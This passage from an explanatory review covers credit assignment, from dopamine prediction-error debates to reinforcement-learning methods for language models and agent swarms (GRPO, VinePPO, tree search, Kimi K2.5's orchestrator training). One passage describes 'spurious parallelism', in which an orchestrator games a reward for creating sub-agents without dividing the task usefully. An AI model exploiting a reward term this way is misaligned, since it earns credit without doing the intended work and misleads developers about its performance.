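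This is a strong reply to the test with free rewards, but it relies on the freedom to choose the theory's states after seeing the results, which Jeong and colleagues had already criticised. They conceded that some other choice of states might make the prediction-error theory fit all their data, but objected that a theory with this freedom cannot be proved wrong. Modelling the interval between trials is reasonable, since mice experience that interval. The experiment with extra rewards did not test whether a single such model also predicts the growing response to sugar in untrained mice and the learning that continued when dopamine was suppressed.

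Evidence from a closely related experiment supports the opposite conclusion. In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, Garr, Cheng and colleagues trained rats with two cues that led to two different foods, then also gave one of the foods without its cue. The rats approached less after the cue for that food, and their dopamine response to the cue also fell. A model that learns causes described these changes better than a standard temporal-difference model did. The team included two members of Jeong's group, and the comparison again depends on which temporal-difference model counts as standard.

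Both sides now agree that dopamine responses to a cue depend on what happens outside the trial, and that some kind of error drives learning, since the looking-back theory also uses errors in the estimated rates of events. To decide between the theories, the two groups would have to fix their lists of states in advance and then predict the results of the same new experiment. Preferably, the experiment would add or remove dopamine at a moment when this should matter under only one of the theories.

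## Language-model agents that can run several branches

During training, developers can give a language model, a program that writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, the same problem eight times and score the eight different answers. The alternatives then have real results, whereas a rat that has run down one arm of a maze cannot return to the same moment and try the other. This feedback falls between bandit and full-information feedback, because it covers several answers but only a tiny sample of those the model could have written.

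### Comparing whole attempts

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) as an alternative to PPO that needs fewer computing resources. When developers train a language model with PPO, they usually train a second network of similar size as the critic. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) estimated that the critic for a 7-billion-parameter model needs 112 GB of memory. GRPO has no critic and instead estimates the expected score on a problem by averaging the scores of a group of attempts.

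*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for answers that score 1 if correct and 0 if not. The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training applies an answer's advantage to all its tokens, making every token in a successful answer more likely and every token in a failed one less likely.

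| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a large effect on training, but the model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all get the same score. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, every attempt will fail in 92% of groups of eight. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often draw far more samples per problem with GRPO than with PPO, because an attempt's advantage is calculated entirely by comparing it with other attempts at the same problem.

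GRPO resembles REINFORCE with an average subtracted from each reward, and it too gives every step in an answer the same credit. Suppose a successful answer has ten steps. The model makes a sign error in the third step, corrects it in the fourth, and in the sixth finds the substitution that solves the problem. All ten steps get +1.73, including the sign error. A failed answer with nine sound steps and one error gets −0.58 for all ten. This misplaced credit averages out only over many attempts.

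Longer tasks make credit assignment harder. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models. An answer to a maths problem may have from 500 to more than 30,000 tokens. A language-model *agent*, which uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor, may take 100 turns and produce more than 100,000 tokens before it gets a score. In a failed attempt, GRPO penalises one wrong tool call on turn 3 and the dozens of correct actions after it equally. The survey also describes an "echo trap", in which agents that learn from whole-attempt scores end up repeating the same actions.

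Zhang estimates in one passage that the learning signal for each action is about 100 times noisier in a 100-turn task than in a single-turn task, but says in another that no such general rule holds. The second statement is safer, because the noise also depends on how the actions are related and on which average the method subtracts.

### Restarting from the middle of an answer

Partway through a problem, a language model's state consists of the problem and the text it has written so far. Feeding both back in lets the model continue from the same point in a different way. VinePPO, a method by Kazemnejad and colleagues, uses this to assign credit to each step. At the end of each step, it has the model complete the answer nine times and takes the share of correct answers as the value of that point. The credit for a step is the value after it minus the value before it.

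Here is how that could work for a correct answer with four steps.

| Point in the answer | Correct continuations | Credit for the step just taken |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 3 of 9 | |
| After step 1 | 3 of 9 | 0 |
| After step 2 | 8 of 9 | +0.56 |
| After step 3 | 8 of 9 | 0 |
| After step 4 | The answer is correct | +0.11 |

These credits are undiscounted temporal-difference errors, with values taken from real continuations instead of a critic's predictions. They add up to 0.67, the final reward of 1 minus the initial one-in-three chance of success. GRPO would have given all four steps the same advantage.

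The numbers estimate the chance that this particular model will finish correctly, so a sound step towards a method the model can't carry out would get negative credit. The numbers are also noisy. If the true chance is one half, the standard error is about 0.17 for an estimate from nine continuations and about 0.24 for the difference between two such estimates. The approach relies on these errors averaging out over many answers.

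Feeding the text back in may not restore the model's exact internal state either. Zhang cites work by Matteson (2026) showing that this mismatch can add noise to the credit for individual tokens, and recommends measuring the noise by repeating branches that should be identical.

### Does better credit repay its cost?

Kazemnejad and colleagues provide one of the clearest tests because their method, VinePPO, differs from PPO only in how it estimates values. They trained two models, RhoMath with 1.1 billion parameters and DeepSeekMath with 7 billion, on school-level problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). They compared VinePPO with PPO, GRPO, and three other methods that give every token in an answer the same weight, using 64 attempts per question to train with each method. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy for both models on both problem sets, and its lead was larger on MATH,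 the harder set.

Comparing methods at an equal number of attempts leaves out the extra continuations. For a ten-step answer, nine continuations from the start of each step make 90, which contain about as much text as 50 complete answers. A fair comparison therefore also has to include time.

| Compared with PPO | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Time per training iteration | Up to 5 times as long | Up to twice as long |
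| Training steps needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times fewer | 2.8 times fewer |
| Total time needed to match it | 3 times less | 1.5 times less |

In these tests, the benefit of better credit assignment outweighed the extra computation. Runs with nine continuations also reached a given accuracy sooner than runs with one or three, even though each iteration took longer.

To find out why PPO did worse, Kazemnejad and colleagues ran 256 continuations from each of many intermediate steps and treated the average result for each step as its true value. PPO's critic was within 0.05 of the true value at most 65% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for VinePPO. For most of the training, the critic picked the best of five possible next steps little more often than chance. Yet it looked well trained by a standard measure of fit. The critic's poor credit assignment may explain why GRPO could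 drop it and lose so little.

The time figures compare VinePPO with PPO. GRPO could have used the same extra computing power for larger groups, and Zhang reports that nobody has systematically tested whether detailed credit or larger groups make better use of a fixed computing budget. He expects detailed credit to become more useful as tasks get longer.

### Growing a tree of attempts

VinePPO uses its extra continuations only to measure values, while tree methods also train on the branches. *TreeRL* (2025) compares the success rate of attempts that pass through a step with the success rate of all attempts at the problem and with the success rate at the previous step. The step's credit is a weighted sum of the two differences. If 75% of attempts through the step succeed, compared with 25% of all attempts and 50% at the previous step, the differences are 0.5 and 0.25.

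*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents that answer questions by searching for information. Each step consists of the model's reasoning, its search and the result. The agent first makes a few separate attempts, then starts new branches from randomly chosen points between their steps. A branch reuses the steps before it, so on average it takes about half as much computation as a full attempt. If the agent makes two full attempts and adds two branches to each, it gets six complete attempts for about the computation of four.

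Each attempt then gets two GRPO advantages, one relative to attempts in the same tree and one relative to all attempts. Suppose two of the three attempts in tree A succeed and all three in tree B fail.

| Attempt | Compared within its tree | Compared with all six | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in A | +0.71 | +1.41 | +2.12 |
| Failure in A | −1.41 | −0.71 | −2.12 |
| Failure in B | 0 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

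The failure in A gets three times the penalty of a failure in B, because the other attempts in A show that success was possible from the steps they share. If all three attempts in A have the same length and separate at the same point, their within-tree advantages cancel out over the steps before that point and affect only the steps where the attempts differ.

Ji and colleagues report that, across 11 question-answering datasets, their tree method consistently outperformed methods that sample separate attempts. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it outperformed them using a quarter of the sampling budget. Growing fewer trees with more branches gives more attempts for the same budget, but more of those attempts begin in the same way, so the agent explores less.

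GiGPO (2025), which Zhang describes, finds moments in a group of separate attempts when the agent was in the same state, such as the same page of an online shop, and compares what happened after the different actions it took there. This requires no restarts or extra attempts, but it gives no comparison for a state that only one attempt reached. States that look the same may also differ in ways the record leaves out.

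Zhang warns against ranking these methods by their published gains, because the papers use different models, tasks and budgets. In a closer check of 42 papers, only 1 of the 15 on reasoning and 9 of the other 27 reported repeated training runs, so some of the published gains may be due to chance in a single run.

### One model that directs many others

Language models can also divide a task among several agents. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a system in which one *orchestrator* plans the work, creates sub-agents as it goes, and combines their reports. Sub-agents can have different tools and can work at the same time. If only the final answer is scored, the structural credit assignment problem returns. A wrong answer may be due to how the orchestrator split the task, a sub-agent misreading a page, or how the orchestrator combined the reports.

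The 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* calls Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 the most openly documented industrial case of a trained orchestrator, though outsiders can't reproduce the full training. Moonshot reports that the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents over 1,500 steps, and that its successor K2.6 can direct 300 over 4,000.

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a training method that avoids dividing credit between the orchestrator and its sub-agents. The sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and training changes only the orchestrator, which treats their reports as observations of the world. The Kimi Team chose this partly because some sub-agents can fail even when the final answer is correct, or do well even when it is wrong. The orchestrator can learn when to use sub-agents and how far to trust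 their reports, but the sub-agents don't learn from their mistakes.

Training only the orchestrator prevents the sub-agents from receiving undeserved credit, but they also learn nothing from the task. The orchestrator adapts to their particular weaknesses, and some of its habits may stop being useful when better sub-agents replace them. Assigning credit over time also remains a problem. The training rule subtracts the average score of a group of attempts, as GRPO does, so a good decision to create a sub-agent and a bad summary of its report get the same advantage if they occur in the same attempt.

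A score for the final answer alone was not enough to teach the orchestrator to delegate. It tended to do everything itself, which the Kimi Team calls *serial collapse*. They therefore added two terms to the reward:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_performance

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents. On its own, this would encourage *spurious parallelism*, in which the orchestrator creates many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully. The second term therefore rewards it when sub-agents finish their subtasks. The weights on these terms, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the quality of the result.

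The team also limits the number of *critical steps*. For each group of sub-agents working in parallel, this number includes only the steps of the slowest one. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which need 10, 6 and 4 steps. The group takes 1 + 10 = 11 critical steps, although the total is 21. Splitting the longest job into two jobs of 5 steps reduces the critical steps to 7, while splitting the shortest job leaves them at 11. The limit therefore gives the orchestrator an incentive to find the slowest sub-agent.

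On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% as a swarm. However, a single agent that discarded old context when its context window filled up scored 74.9%, so much of the gain may come from managing memory better. On WideSearch, which requires collecting large numbers of facts, the swarm raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0% and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. Because these tests compare a swarm with a single agent, they don't show whether also training the sub-agents would have worked better or worse.

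Other methods try to divide the credit among agents. Zhang describes M-GRPO, which estimates an agent's contribution by comparing results from different teams, then uses GRPO within each agent's work. SHARP samples different combinations of agents to approximate Shapley values, with a reported average improvement of 14.1% over other multi-agent methods. Leaving out each agent in turn is simpler, but a swarm of 100 agents would need 100 extra runs.

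Credit also depends on which average an agent's scores are compared with. If a coding agent usually scores 0.8 and a search agent usually scores 0.2, comparing both with a shared average of 0.5 makes nearly everything the coder does look good and nearly everything the searcher does look bad. The Dr. MAS method instead compares each agent's scores with that agent's own average, which made training more stable in its developers' experiments.

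### When nobody can rewind the world

According to Zhang, to measure what an action caused, an experimenter has to restore the situation that existed before the action, then run both the action and an alternative from there. Both branches must continue under the same policy, scoring rule and treatment of chance. The average difference in score is then an unbiased estimate of the action's effect under those conditions. Restoring the text restores nearly everything that matters in a maths problem, but if the agent edits files or books flights, the experimenter also has to restore the files, databases and websites.

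Without such a restoration, a record of what happened may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an example that could arise when an agent updates software on a server. The agent restarts the server before half of the updates, and every update succeeds. Its choice of when to restart happens to depend on a property of the server that the record omits. Perhaps restarting is always harmless, and the updates that followed a restart would have failed without it. Always restarting would then give a success rate of 100%, compared with 50% for never restarting. But if updates always work without a restart, and a restart would have ruined the ones that had none, those rates are reversed. The records are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them would not help.

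Restoring an agent's environment is sometimes possible but slow. Zhang notes that resetting a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system, can take from seconds to minutes. At 30 seconds each, the resets for the 90 continuations of a ten-step task would take 45 minutes if run one after another. When resets are this slow, the critic that GRPO removed becomes useful again. AgentPRM (2025) avoids the delay by training a critic with temporal-difference learning, and reports needing an eighth as many samples as a method that reruns the environment.

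Some actions have effects that nobody can undo. An email may already have reached its reader, and a payment on a live system may have triggered other payments. If an agent asks a customer an irritating question, it can't find out how the same customer would have answered a better one. A robot that drops a glass can try again with another glass, but the first is still broken. Developers can replace the customer with a language model and the robot's kitchen with a simulator, and can restart either one, but the credit they measure is then only as accurate as the replacement.

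An agent can still run several branches while in use if it limits its tests to things it can copy. A coding agent could try three repairs on separate copies of a program, run the tests on each, and install the best one. It would see the test results for all three repairs, but it would see how only the installed one affected the program's users.

A deployed agent can't observe what a different action would have done to anything it can't copy. Several recent methods use a language model to review a finished attempt and estimate what a different action would have achieved. C3 (2026), for example, subtracts the score the model predicts for the same attempt with one turn replaced by a default from the real score. Zhang classes such estimates as relative to the model that makes them. If that model wrongly predicts that a customer would have accepted an apology, the agent gets blamed for not offering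 one.

Zhang also points out that most current methods don't distinguish a bad decision from a reasonable one made without crucial information, or from a deliberate attempt to find something out. An agent that calls the wrong service because its documentation is out of date may need better documentation rather than a change to its policy. GRPO would penalise the call whenever the whole attempt scored below average.

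Developers can run both actions in a sandbox and compare the results with the credit a language model assigned from imagined branches. A model that passes this check could still misjudge a live system whose users behave differently, and nobody can repeat the check there because only one of the actions can be run.
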